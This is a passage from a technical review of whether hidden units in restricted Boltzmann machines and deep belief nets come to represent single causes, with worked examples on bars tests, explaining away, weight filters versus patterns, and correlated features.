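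That need probably comes from their approximation, not from the bars test itself. With 16 bars at a probability of 0.625, about one image in 18,000 has fewer than three bars. Saund's dense set of 2,000 images probably contained none, but his model still found all 16 bars.

In the 2009 paper, the bars had different colours and the nearest one hid those behind it. Lücke and colleagues found all eight bars on a 4 × 4 grid in 88% of runs and seven in the rest. When they raised the average from two bars per image to three, the success rate dropped to 26%. Considering larger sets of active causes didn't help, so they attributed the drop to the difficulty of the data.

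The strongest-cause rule is useful for sound recordings as well as drawn bars, because the loudest sound largely determines the energy at each pitch and moment. Lücke and Sahani mixed six speech sounds at random, converted the mixtures to pictures of logarithmic energy by pitch and time, and gave the main algorithm 12 hidden units. The algorithm separated all six sounds in 21 of 25 runs.

### Belief nets and RBMs

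These models are not much like a DBN. The rectified Gaussian belief net that Hinton and Ghahramani (1997) describe in *Generative Models for Discovering Sparse Distributed Representations* is closer. It is a layered generative network whose connections all point downwards, as in the lower layers of a DBN, but each unit outputs zero or any positive number. To infer the hidden states behind an image, the network updates each unit in turn, taking account of the others, and repeats this 16 times.

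The images had 6 × 6 pixels. For each one, the program chose an orientation, drew each of the six bars of that orientation with probability 0.3 at a random brightness, and then added noise to every pixel. The network had 24 hidden units in its first layer and one above them. After ten passes through 1,000 images, each of the 12 bars had a unit of its own, and strong negative biases kept the other 12 units off. The top unit had learned the orientation. It was on for 85% of new images with vertical bars and off for 89% of those with horizontal bars.

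Hinton and Ghahramani trained two simpler models on the same images, and both learned mixed units, whereas the first model had learned aligned ones. Factor analysis, in which the hidden values are continuous and add up, produced 24 patterns that each spread positive and negative weights across the whole image. A mixture of Gaussians, which assigns each image to one hidden unit, learned whole images as prototypes, some showing single bars and others showing frequent combinations.

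But each of these images has bars in only one orientation, so the bars never cross, which removes the overlap that makes the original test hard. Roussel, Cocco and Monasson (2021), in *Barriers and Dynamical Paths in Alternating Gibbs Sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained an RBM on images with the same restriction, and each hidden unit came to focus on a single bar. They used real-valued hidden units and a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

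*Bars problem for RBM training* (2026), an apparently unreviewed set of code and notes, tests an ordinary RBM on bars that do cross. The images are 4 × 4 grids in which each of eight bars appears with probability 1/8. The RBM has eight on/off hidden units and learns from 2,000 images by one-step contrastive divergence, with a sparsity penalty. This is the closest of these experiments to the first layer of a DBN.

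Over ten random starts, the RBM recovered an average of 7.0 of the 8 bars, and it recovered all eight in only two starts. In the run described in detail, it recovered seven. When a bar is missing, one unit usually duplicates another or stays partly mixed. With 16 hidden units, the RBM recovered all eight bars in the one run reported, though some units still held slightly mixed patterns. Removing the sparsity penalty reduced the share of starts that recovered at least seven bars from eight in ten to roughly half.

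These scores are generous because the threshold for recovery is low. The code measures each unit's "purity" as the cosine similarity between its weights and the closest single bar, and it counts a bar as recovered if a unit scores at least 0.5. On this grid, an image of two crossing bars scores 0.76, two parallel bars score 0.71, and a single pixel scores 0.5. A bar can therefore count as recovered even when the unit that matches it is thoroughly mixed. The average purity of 0.90 in the detailed run is more reassuring, because it means that at most three of the eight units could have been equal blends of two bars.

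Adjacent rows in this test share no pixels, so the missing bar can't overlap heavily with a neighbour such as the next row, contrary to the suggestion in the notes. The failure looks more like the one Lücke and Sahani saw in a quite different model, where a duplicate unit left too few units for the remaining bars.

### Independent sources in Gaussian-binary RBMs

A Gaussian-binary RBM has on/off hidden units and real-valued visible units, which suit photographs better than on/off visible units do. In *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics*, Melchior, Wang and Wiskott (2017) tested whether such a network separates two independent sources. Each source was a random number, usually near zero and occasionally large. They mixed the sources in random proportions to make two visible values, then whitened the result.

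Of 200 RBMs with two hidden units each, 110 recovered both sources. In the other 90, both units aligned with the same source, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. These 90 networks missed one of the causes, but they didn't mix features, because each unit still aligned with a single source. They fitted the data as well as the 110 did. RBMs with four hidden units always found both sources, without needing a sparsity penalty.

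Units could also align with the causes in RBMs that modeled the data poorly. On average, the two-unit RBMs closed only about a fifth of the gap in log probability between a plain Gaussian and the true distribution, while the four-unit RBMs closed nearly two thirds. Wang, Melchior and Wiskott (2012), in *An Analysis of Gaussian-Binary Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Natural Images*, had already found that these networks can learn independent components while fitting the distribution poorly. Their result depended on the variance the model assumes for each visible unit. When they set it above the variance of the whitened data, the weights shrank to almost nothing.

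Whitening probably made this task easier than the bars task in one respect. It puts the directions of the two sources at right angles, so a unit whose weights point along one source gets no input from the other. In the bars task, a row and a column share a pixel, so a unit whose weights match a row perfectly still gets some input from every column that crosses that row.

Melchior and colleagues trained on patches of photographs and obtained edge filters similar to those from independent component analysis. With a common training recipe, the filters looked like noise even after 200 passes through the data. A higher learning rate, with a cap on the size of each update, produced the edges. They therefore attributed the trouble that Krizhevsky and others had reported to the training procedure rather than the model.

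### What differs between success and failure

The table sets the main experiments side by side. A blank means that the paper doesn't report the figure.

| Experiment | Causes | Probability of each | How causes combine | Hidden units | Causes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saund, principal components | 6 | 1/3 | side by side | 4 | none separately |
| Saund, Harmonium | 6 | 1/3 | side by side | | none separately |
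| Saund, penalized disagreement | 6 | 1/3 | side by side | 6 | all |
| Saund, soft OR | 16 | 1/8 | OR | | all |
| Saund, soft OR | 16 | 0.625 | OR | | all |
| Hinton and Ghahramani | 12 | 0.3 within one orientation | never cross | 24 | all |
| Lücke and Sahani, main algorithm | 10 | 0.2 | OR | 10 | all in 81% of runs |
| Lücke and Sahani, main algorithm | 10 | 0.2 | OR | 12 | all in 100% of runs |
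| Lücke and Sahani, main algorithm | 10 | 0.3 | OR | 20 | all in 92% of runs |
| Lücke and colleagues, coloured bars | 8 | 0.25 | nearest hides the rest | 8 | all in 88% of runs |
| Lücke and colleagues, coloured bars | 8 | 0.375 | nearest hides the rest | 8 | all in 26% of runs |
| Melchior and colleagues | 2 | always present | sum | 2 | both in 55% of runs |
| Melchior and colleagues | 2 | always present | sum | 4 | both in 100% of runs |
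| *Bars problem for RBM training* | 8 | 1/8 | OR | 8 | 7 on average, all in 2 of 10 runs |
| *Bars problem for RBM training* | 8 | 1/8 | OR | 16 | all in the one run reported |

Networks that learn without labels, including RBMs, can give each cause its own unit. Having more hidden units than causes is the best-supported condition for this, because three groups varied the number of units within the same kind of model and each recovered more of the causes with more units. Crowded images generally made recovery harder, except with Saund's dense bars. A sparsity penalty helped the RBM on crossing bars, but the RBMs with two independent sources did well without one.

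The evidence for Saund's own explanation is weaker. His rule and the strongest-cause rule both come from models that infer the hidden causes jointly, so comparing them with an RBM changes both the rule for combining causes and the way causes are inferred. The 2026 RBM also adds up votes in the way Saund objected to, yet it usually learns a unit for each of seven of the eight bars. An OR-like rule may make aligned units more likely, but they can form without one.

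## Why does detecting one feature require suppressing others?

Unlike Saund's model, an RBM computes its hidden units without searching jointly for causes. This difference matters when features overlap, as in a three-pixel image where feature a = (1, 1, 0) darkens the left and middle pixels and feature b = (0, 1, 1) darkens the middle and right ones.

### Explaining away

Suppose a and b each appear in a tenth of the images, independently, and an observer sees that the middle pixel is dark while the two outer pixels are covered. Either feature could have darkened it, so the probability that a is present rises from 0.10 to 0.53 (0.10 divided by 0.19, the probability that at least one of them is present). If the observer then learns that b is present, the dark pixel is no longer evidence for a, and the probability of a drops back to 0.10. Learning instead that b is absent would raise it to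 1. In this pattern, called explaining away, two independent causes become dependent once we see an effect that either could have produced.

Uncovering the outer pixels removes the uncertainty about each feature only if those pixels are free of noise. Otherwise some uncertainty remains, and a good guess about one feature still depends on the other.

In a directed model, where hidden causes generate the image from the top down, the hidden units therefore have to affect one another during inference. Ghahramani and Hinton, in *Hierarchical Non-linear Factor Analysis and Topographic Maps*, name the neglect of explaining away as a main reason why purely bottom-up inference had failed in layered belief networks. They adopt a remedy from Lee and Seung, which connects each pair of hidden units with a weight of minus the dot product of their features. Here that is −(a·b) = −1. If the hidden activities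 y_a and y_b are real numbers, the best value of each given the other is

y_a = (a·x − y_b)/2

y_b = (b·x − y_a)/2

where x is the image. Show this network feature b alone, with both activities starting at zero. The middle pixel first pushes y_a to 1/2. Then y_b goes to 3/4, which pulls y_a down to 1/8, and the two soon approach 0 and 1. Neither unit has a negative weight to any pixel, because the correction comes from the other unit.

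### Why the hidden units of an RBM cannot do this

The hidden units of an RBM are independent given the image, so unit b cannot affect unit a directly. The presence of b can lower unit a's activity only through the pixels and a's own weights.

Hinton's slide *Independence relationships of hidden variables in three types of model* compares causal models with products of experts, the family that includes RBMs. The two are mirror images:

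| Hidden units | Causal model | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the data | independent, so generation is easy | dependent ("rejecting away") |
| Given the data | dependent (explaining away) | independent, so inference is easy |

Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003), in *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, explain rejecting away with an impractically slow procedure for generating data. The procedure picks a value for each feature independently, then discards the whole set if no image could produce that combination. In the remaining sets, the features are no longer independent, because the value of one limits what the others can be. Their features are real numbers computed directly from the input, but on/off hidden units limit one another in the same way.

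For an RBM we can calculate its size. Give each pixel a bias of −3 and each hidden unit a weight of +6 to the pixels of its feature, the settings that made pixels behave almost like a logical OR in the bars example. Adding up the model's probabilities over all images gives

p(h) ∝ e^(c·h) Π_i (1 + e^(b_i + Σ_j W_ij h_j))

Each outer pixel has a connection to only one of the units, so it cannot link them. The middle pixel can. It multiplies the odds that a is on, when b is on rather than off, by

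(1 + e^9)(1 + e^(−3)) / (1 + e^3)² ≈ 19

The hidden biases do not affect this factor, so when the RBM runs freely, a and b occur together far more often than independent causes would. Given an image, explaining away divides the same odds by 19. The two effects cancel exactly, so the hidden units are independent given the image. Hinton and colleagues called a prior that produces this cancellation "complementary", and their training method for DBNs depends on it.

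The cancellation gives the right answer if the two features occur together that often. If they are independent, correct inference requires explaining away, which an RBM with these weights doesn't do. Adding a second RBM on top doesn't change this, because the upward pass still computes each first-layer unit without using the states of the other units in that layer.

This drawback may be acceptable for some purposes. Teh and colleagues consider causal models clearly more appropriate for separating mixed sounds, where there is good reason to believe the sources are independent. They see no reason to prefer a causal model in advance if the aim is to model the probability of the data or find interpretable structure in it.

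### Subtracting a feature with weights

We set aside the sigmoid for now and consider only the weighted sum w·x. If unit a's weights equal feature a, this sum is 2 when a is present alone and 1 when b is present alone, so the unit responds to the wrong feature at half strength.

A response of exactly 1 to a and 0 to b requires w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 0. Every solution has the form (1 − t, t, −t). To choose among them, suppose each pixel carries independent noise of variance s². The noise in the response then has variance

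s²(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) = s²(1 − 2t + 3t²)

which is smallest at t = 1/3. The weights are (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The table compares them with two simpler detectors, both scaled to give 1 for a alone.

| Weights | b alone | Both, if pixels add | Both, if pixels saturate | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 | s²/2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | s² |
| (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2s²/3 |

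The negative weight is on the right pixel, which a does not affect. That pixel is useful because it shows how much of the middle pixel's darkness comes from b. The detector (1, 0, 0) also does not respond to b, but only because it discards the middle pixel, and it lets through 50% more noise.

Complete subtraction isn't always best. The detector with weights (1/2, 1/2, 0) has the least noise of the three, at the price of a response to b. If the two causes are independent and each varies with variance u, the weights that estimate a with the smallest average squared error are proportional to

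(2 + s²/u) a − b

Without noise, this is 2a − b, the detector just derived. When s² equals u, it becomes 3a − b = (3, 2, −1), and the unit responds to b a fifth as strongly as to a. As the noise increases further, this fraction approaches a half. Some mixing is therefore correct when the image is noisy, at least for a unit that must estimate its cause with a single weighted sum.

A hidden unit also has a bias, and a high threshold can replace part of the subtraction. With weights (1, 1, 0), the unit's input is at least 2 when a is present and at most 1 when it is absent, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the cases without any negative weight. But this detector tolerates less noise than the subtracting one. If the pixels add, the nearest image lies 0.35 from the dividing line, compared with 0.61 for the subtracting detector with a threshold of 1/2. The method also fails when other features can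 together darken everything that a darkens, as they nearly do in Saund's dense bar images.

So far, pixel values have mostly added where features overlap. If the middle pixel can only be dark or blank, a and b together make (1, 1, 1) instead of (1, 2, 1), and the subtracting detector subtracts too much. Its response to a falls from 1 to 2/3 when b is present, so it is mixed in the same way as the suppressed unit in the first section. Of the linear detectors that output 0 for an empty image, only (1, 0, 0) is correct for all four combinations of a and b.

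The bars test has no equivalent of that clean left pixel. Even if pixel values added where bars overlap, no weighted sum on the 5 × 5 grid could respond to one bar and ignore the other nine, because all five rows add up to the same image as all five columns. A detector that gives 1 for row one and 0 for every column must therefore give the other rows −1/4 on average. Weights of 1/5 inside row one and −1/20 outside it do this. The overlap among the bars forces some suppression however well the network learns.

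### The same weights must draw the feature

Because an RBM's connections are symmetric, the weights that detect a feature also generate it. Suppose first that the pixels are real-valued and that each active hidden unit adds its weights to the image. When only unit a is active, the subtracting weights produce the image (2/3, 1/3, −1/3). The left pixel is twice as dark as the middle one, though they should match, and the right pixel is negative, which makes it lighter than a blank pixel.

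When unit b, with weights (−1/3, 1/3, 2/3), is on as well, the errors partly cancel. Together the two units produce (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), which is proportional to a + b = (1, 2, 1). Tripling the weights makes the output for the pair exactly right, but unit a alone then produces (2, 1, −1) instead of (1, 1, 0). If each unit's weights equaled its feature, every output would be correct, but unit a would again respond to b at half strength. As long as the two features overlap, no single weight vector can both reproduce a correctly and avoid responding to b.

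On/off pixels reduce this conflict because a pixel's total input only needs to be well above or below zero. For example, in one RBM with hand-chosen weights, unit a has weights (6, 6, −1.7), unit b has weights (−1.7, 6, 6), the pixel biases are −3, and the hidden biases are −7.3.

| Features present | Probability that unit a turns on | Darkness of the three pixels when the matching units are on |
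|---|---|---|
| Neither | below 0.01 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |
| a only | 0.99 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.01 |
| b only | 0.05 | 0.01, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.79, above 0.99, 0.79 |

When this RBM runs freely, each unit is on about a fifth of the time, and the two are almost independent. The weights of −1.7 cancel the factor of 19 that the shared pixel would otherwise produce. They also lower unit a's response to b. The drawback is visible in the last row, where the outer pixels are paler than they should be.

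Unit a is still mixed by the strict definition, since b lowers its probability from 0.99 to 0.95. In practice it is a good detector of a, even though it also has a weight on a pixel that belongs only to b. This example proves that such weights exist for one small overlap, but not that training reaches them or that they still work when many features overlap.

### Filters and patterns

The same problem turns up in brain imaging, where researchers train linear classifiers on many recording channels and then look at the weights to see where a signal comes from. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-channel example in which the weights mislead. The first channel records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers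 the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), and the second channel is weighted as strongly as the first even though it contains none of the signal.

In a second, more extreme example, two conditions differ in their average on channel one but not on channel two, and the noise in the channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel two twice the weight of channel one. Using both channels raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

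Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*, and the way the signal shows up across the channels a *pattern*. A filter has to amplify the signal while suppressing everything else, and the two demands can pull its weights in different directions. In general we can't read the location of a signal, or even whether it raises or lowers a channel, from the filter. But for linear models there is an exact conversion:

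A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹

The columns of W are the filters, and the columns of A are the corresponding patterns. Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the channels, and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the filters' outputs. For a single filter, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the filter's output.

In the three-pixel example, with independent causes, additive pixels and no noise, the filter (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) converts to the pattern (1, 1, 0), which is a. The negative weight disappears because a has no effect on the right pixel. The conversion doesn't show whether a unit is aligned, though. As Haufe and colleagues point out, the patterns are only as correct as the decomposition behind them, so a filter that mixes two signals yields the pattern of the mixture. If two causes tend to occur together, converting one filter at a time gives a pattern that also includes the other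 cause's channels, even if the filter detects its own cause perfectly. Converting both filters together removes that error.

A filter is proportional to its pattern when the outputs are uncorrelated and the channels are uncorrelated with equal variances. Whitening produces such channels, which is consistent with the success of Melchior and colleagues' RBMs on whitened mixtures. Images of bars have correlated pixels, but an RBM must still use one vector as both filter and pattern. A pale or negative patch in a picture of an RBM unit's weights may therefore reflect a correction for another feature, so it is useful to plot the covariance between the unit and the pixels beside the weights.

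### A network that discounts surface area

Stoianov and Zorzi (2012), in *Emergence of a ‘visual number sense’ in hierarchical generative models*, reported something like this subtraction in a trained DBN. They asked whether a network could become sensitive to the number of objects in an image without being trained to count. Number is hard to isolate because more objects usually cover more area.

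Their DBN had two hidden layers and learned without labels from 51,200 binary images of rectangles on a 30 × 30 grid. The images combined every number of rectangles from 1 to 32 with each of eight total areas, so either number or area could vary while the other stayed fixed. This makes them suitable for testing whether units align with a single cause.

For each unit in the second hidden layer, Stoianov and Zorzi fitted the regression

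activity = β₀ + β_N log(number) + β_A log(total area)

One group of units had a large coefficient for number and a coefficient near zero for area, and a separate group had the reverse. The average activity of the number units followed the logarithm of number closely (R² = 0.82) and hardly changed with area.

The first layer helps explain how the number units discount total area. Most first-layer units were centre-surround detectors, which compare a small spot with its surroundings, and these covered the image evenly. Each number unit received strong input from the detectors in one region and inhibition from a few first-layer units that tracked total area. These area units act like the right pixel in the three-pixel example, which provides no evidence for the wanted feature but shows how much to subtract. A weighted sum of the average activities of the two kinds of first-layer unit predicted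 the number units' average activity well, and a simplified mathematical model behaved similarly.

There is good evidence that the second layer as a whole separates number from area. A linear classifier reading the layer judged whether new images had more objects than a reference number (8 or 16) with 93% accuracy. It was about as sensitive to small differences in number as human adults are, even when the researchers fixed the objects' size, fixed their total area or varied their shapes. It did slightly worse with images at two different densities.

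The evidence about single units is weaker. In *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense*, Zorzi and Testolin (2017) repeated the regression on a similar network, with all variables scaled to run from 0 to 1. They counted a unit as a number unit if the regression explained at least 10% of the variance in its activity and its area coefficient was below 0.1 in absolute value, so a unit could qualify with most of its variance unexplained. Location probably accounts for some of that variance, because the number units in the 2012 network responded to objects in one part of the image. These units are aligned with a single cause if the cause is the number of objects in that region, but mixed if number and position are separate causes.

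Zorzi and Testolin also applied the test before any learning in the second layer, when its units had random connections to a first layer of ready-made centre-surround detectors. 23 of its 400 units already passed, so a unit can pass this test without having learned to discount anything. After training, 62 passed, and most of the increase came from units whose activity falls as the number of objects rises.

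A harder test gave clearer evidence of learning. Zorzi and Testolin had a classifier choose which of two sets had more objects when total area, outline length and object size all pointed to the wrong answer. When one set had twice as many objects as the other, the untrained network was right 65% of the time and the trained one 96%. When the same cues pointed to the right answer, both scored above 95%. Training evidently made the layer much less dependent on area and similar cues.

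It is less certain that the area units do the discounting. The first layer of the 2017 network contained only centre-surround detectors, so any discounting had to come from how the second layer weighted them. *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization* proposes a different mechanism, which divides each unit's response by the activity around it. An RBM lacks this kind of competition. The paper also cites an untrained convolutional network whose units were sensitive to number. A direct test on the 2012 network would be to cut the inhibitory connections from the area units and repeat the regression. If the area units do the discounting, the number units should start to respond to area.

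Agrillo (2012), in *Once upon a time there was complex numerical estimation*, notes that the rectangles in the images were always at least one pixel apart, whereas real objects often hide one another. The network had to discount a correlated quantity, but its task was easier in that it never had to determine which of two objects had darkened a shared pixel.

### Features that share no pixels

Suppression explains two kinds of mixing. A unit has negative weights to pixels that belong to other features, and its activity falls when a second feature appears alongside the one it detects. If suppression is incomplete, the unit can also have a weak positive response to a feature that overlaps with the one it detects.

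This explanation doesn't account for a unit that responds to unrelated features, such as the one that fires for both dog noses and metal poles. If we add a fourth pixel to the example, and a third feature d = (0, 0, 0, 1) that darkens only that pixel, the best noise-resistant detector for a that ignores both b and d is (2/3, 1/3, −1/3, 0). Because a and d don't overlap, the detector doesn't need to subtract anything for d, and a positive weight on the fourth pixel would only add noise and false alarms.

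In deeper layers, d can indirectly raise the activity of the detector for a by switching off a lower unit that was inhibiting it. This requires the inhibiting unit to be on already, so it would not explain a strong response to d in an otherwise empty image unless that unit is on by default. An experimenter can test this by showing d alone and recording both the detector and the lower units that inhibit it. If the detector turns on strongly while its inhibitors don't change, suppression isn't the reason.

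## What happens when features tend to occur together?

Co-occurrence can explain why one unit would respond to two features that share no pixels, which suppression can't. If two features usually appear in the same images, a unit that responds to both captures a real pattern in the data.

Suppose that causes A and B are each present in half of the images. If they were independent, both would appear in 25% of images. Suppose instead that both appear in 40%, so that neither appears in 40% and each appears alone in 10%. Each cause has variance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and their covariance is

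P(both) − P(A) P(B) = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15

The images then vary most along the sum, (A + B)/√2, which has variance 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. The other main direction is the difference, (A − B)/√2, with variance 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. Both directions mix the two causes. If the causes were independent, the variance would be 0.25 in every direction in the plane of A and B, so variances and covariances alone would provide no basis for picking one direction over another.

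The next table shows how much a joint unit helps a network that must summarise both causes in one number and reconstruct them from it with a linear formula. Each error is the mean squared error, summed over A and B.

| Images with both | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | Error if the unit follows A | Error if the unit follows the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (independent) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
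| 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 49% | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 50% (always together) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a very weak positive correlation makes the sum the leading direction, as long as A and B vary equally. A weaker correlation only narrows the gap between the two variances. But with a second unit the advantage disappears, because one unit for A and one for B reconstruct everything without error.

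### Why an RBM cannot ignore co-occurrence

Training also favors linking the two features, even when the RBM has enough units. Suppose that A and B share no pixels, unit a connects only to A's pixels, and unit b connects only to B's. The energy then splits into two parts with no variable in common, so the model generates A and B independently. It produces both in 25% of its images instead of 40%, which lowers the log probability by 0.28 bits per image, however well each unit reproduces its own feature.

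If each feature is a single pixel, one joint unit removes this loss completely. The unit is on half the time, and each feature appears with probability 0.89 when the unit is on and 0.11 when it is off. Both features then appear together in (0.89² + 0.11²)/2 = 40% of images, which is the correct rate.

An RBM can also fit the co-occurrence without a joint unit, using only slight mixing. Suppose each feature has five pixels and the settings are as before, with a bias of −3 for each pixel and a weight of +6 from each unit to its own pixels. If each unit also has a weight of about +0.3 to the other feature's pixels, and the hidden biases are suitable, the RBM generates both features in 40% of its images. The presence of B then adds about 1.5 to unit a's input, whereas the presence of A adds 30. Unit a is mixed by the strict definition, but on clean images it is on exactly when A is present, whether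 or not B is present.

A DBN can avoid even this misalignment, because a unit in its second hidden layer can connect to both a and b and make them more likely to be on together while they stay perfectly aligned. But the first RBM is trained before the second exists, so it has to account for the co-occurrence by itself, and its weights are frozen by the time the second layer could do so instead.

Hinton and Ghahramani's belief net learned to represent features and their shared cause in separate layers in this way. Each training image had bars of only one orientation, so any given pair of vertical bars appeared together in 4.5% of images, twice the 2.25% expected if the bars were independent. The network still learned one unit per bar, and its top unit represented the orientation. However, the correlation between two such bars is only about 0.18, compared with 0.6 in the example above. The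 network also inferred its hidden units jointly, which a DBN doesn't do.

### The directions that an RBM learns first

A model that can separate two causes may still begin by merging them. Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, worked out which patterns emerge first in an RBM's weights. They wrote the weight matrix as a sum of modes:

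W = Σ_α w_α u^α (v^α)ᵀ

Here u^α is a pattern over the pixels, v^α is a pattern over the hidden units, and w_α is the strength of the mode. (This is the singular value decomposition, which exists for any matrix.) While the weights are small, an RBM behaves almost like a linear model. Decelle and colleagues showed that in a linear model the pixel patterns rotate until they match the principal components of the data, which are the directions in which it varies most. For pixels coded as −1 and +1, each strength then follows

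dw_α/dt = w_α (s_α − 1/(1 − w_α²))

where s_α is the variance of the data along u^α. A weak mode grows only if s_α exceeds 1, the variance of a single unrelated pixel. It stops growing when w_α² = 1 − 1/s_α. Any mode below the threshold fades away.

With five pixels per feature, the example above has variance 8 along the sum and 2 along the difference. Both exceed the threshold, but at first the sum grows at rate 7 and the difference at rate 1. By the time the sum has grown a hundredfold, the difference hasn't quite doubled. If each feature covered only one pixel, the variances would be 1.6 and 0.4, and in this approximation the difference would never grow.

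Each hidden unit's weights combine all the modes, in proportions set by that unit's entries in the patterns v^α. While only the sum has grown, every unit's weights are a multiple of the same picture of A and B together, so every unit that has learned anything is mixed. Once the difference has grown too, a unit aligns with A only if it has equal amounts of the sum and the difference. With other proportions it stays mixed, even though the layer as a whole can now distinguish A from B.

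Decelle and colleagues checked the theory on MNIST with a binary RBM. After one pass through the data, the strongest modes matched the principal components, as the linear theory predicts, but after ten passes they no longer did. The linear theory also predicted that about 50 modes would grow, but about 250 eventually did in an RBM with 400 hidden units. Later training clearly does more than learn principal components, but pictures of the deformed modes don't show whether any unit aligned with a single cause.

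The same three researchers extended the analysis to the non-linear stage in *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and related learning dynamics* (2018). A later review by Decelle and Furtlehner, *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory* (2020), describes a case where the data came from a ring of pixels whose neighbours tend to agree. With a few hidden units, each unit's weights peaked at a different place on the ring, and the peaks repelled one another. Co-occurrence therefore doesn't have to make all the units copies of each other. But if every pixel counts as a separate cause, a unit whose peak covers several neighbours is still mixed.

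### Learning the sum, then the difference

Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, followed this process to the end for two overlapping patterns. Each pattern assigns −1 or +1 to every pixel, and the two agree on a fraction (1 + κ)/2 of the pixels. The data cluster around each pattern and its negative. The principal components are again the sum and difference of the patterns.

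They analysed an RBM with two hidden units whose values follow a Gaussian distribution. The component along the sum grows exponentially at rate r²(1 + κ)/2 and the component along the difference at rate p²(1 − κ)/2, where r and p depend on how tightly the data cluster, and r is larger than p. When the component along the sum becomes strong enough, the model abruptly splits its images into two groups. It separates each group into its two patterns only after the component along the difference has grown too. These abrupt changes are phase transitions, like the one in which iron becomes magnetic as it cools. With more patterns, the model goes through a longer series of transitions, separating coarse groups first and individual patterns last.

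After the last transition, the model fits the data, but its units may still be mixed. The probability of an image depends on the two weight vectors only through

(v·w¹)² + (v·w²)²

which stays the same if we rotate the pair of weight vectors within their plane. A unit for each pattern, or one unit for the sum and one for the difference (suitably scaled), can therefore fit the data equally well. Bachtis and colleagues often found that the final weights did not match the patterns exactly. On/off hidden units don't have this exact freedom, so this particular reason for mixing doesn't carry over to the RBMs in an ordinary DBN.

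The order of learning does carry over to on/off units. Bachtis and colleagues trained binary RBMs on MNIST, celebrity faces and human genomes, and found sharp transitions in all three. On the genome data, the leading modes matched the principal components at first, then diverged from them as the model found better ways to encode the data. The researchers tracked modes rather than single units, and nobody knows the true causes behind these datasets, so we can't tell from the result whether the better encoding also aligned units more closely with single causes.

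### How much data it takes to separate two patterns

One can check whether units find the true patterns by generating the data with an RBM whose weights are known. *Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning* (Hou, Wong and Huang, 2019) uses two RBMs, each with two hidden units. The "teacher" generates the examples, and the "student" infers the teacher's weights from them. All weights are −1 or +1. The overlap q between the teacher's two patterns is 0 if they agree on half of the pixels and 1 if they are identical.

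As the number of examples rises, the student goes through four stages:

1. It learns nothing.
2. Both student units learn the same weights, which capture only what the teacher's patterns have in common.
3. The student's units become different from each other, but each still resembles both of the teacher's patterns equally.
4. Each student unit matches a different pattern.

At one noise level, learning begins at about one example per pixel when the patterns don't overlap. An overlap of 0.3 reduces this to 0.60 examples per pixel, and an overlap of 0.8 to 0.33. But a larger overlap also raises the amount of data needed to reach the last stage, so similar patterns are easier to detect but harder to tell apart. A student with a moderate amount of data will therefore have two mixed units, even though the teacher's units are not mixed.

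In *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), Thériault, Tosello and Tantari found the same stages with three hidden units. Their theory, like Hou and colleagues', predicts that strong overlap can reduce how well the student matches the teacher, but their simulations with three units showed little reduction. When the patterns didn't overlap, the problem split into separate one-unit problems, and student units usually matched patterns one to one. Any spare units pointed in unrelated directions.

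These experiments vary both how much patterns overlap and how often their causes co-occur, which are not quite the same thing. In a teacher with two hidden units, the correlation between the units is tanh(β²q), where β measures how strongly they drive the pixels and q is the overlap between their patterns. With β = 1 and q = 0.3, the correlation is 0.29, so the units agree in 65% of examples. This correlation is the "rejecting away" described earlier, measured in the data. An experiment that kept the patterns fixed and varied only how often they appeared together would separate the two effects.

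The student also has an easier task than most networks, because an RBM of the right form generated its data. Thériault and colleagues note that ordinary RBM training shows transitions like the earlier ones, but that it is unclear whether the last one, which matches units to patterns one to one, can happen without a teacher. All of this work concerns single RBMs. The same reasoning applies to the first layer of a DBN, which is trained as an RBM, but a higher layer learns from hidden activities that may already mix the causes.

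### Models that assume independent causes

The largest experiment on correlated causes used variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a short list of numbers and reconstruct the input from them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), by Träuble and colleagues, reports on 4,260 models meant to give each known factor its own number. When two factors were correlated in the training data, existing methods failed to separate them.

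Träuble and colleagues also argue that a model that fits the data well can't separate the causes in this setting, for the same reason as the RBM with no cross-connections. The hidden numbers in these models are independent before any data is observed. If each number followed one cause, the model would generate independent causes, so A and B would appear together in 25% of images instead of 40%. A model that reproduces the 40% must therefore mix the causes in at least one hidden number.

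The argument doesn't apply directly to a DBN, because its hidden units can be dependent even before conditioning on any data. In a single RBM, the small cross-weights make the hidden units dependent, and in a DBN, the layers above can do the same. Applying the experimental result to DBNs is therefore an analogy. It gives a reason to expect trouble with correlated causes, but it doesn't prove that a well-fitting DBN must have strongly mixed units.

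Träuble and colleagues also found that a small number of labels was enough to realign the mixed numbers after training, so the information about each cause was evidently still there. A similar repair should work for a layer that stores the sum and the difference on separate units, but not for one that has learned only the sum.

### When extreme values matter more than correlation

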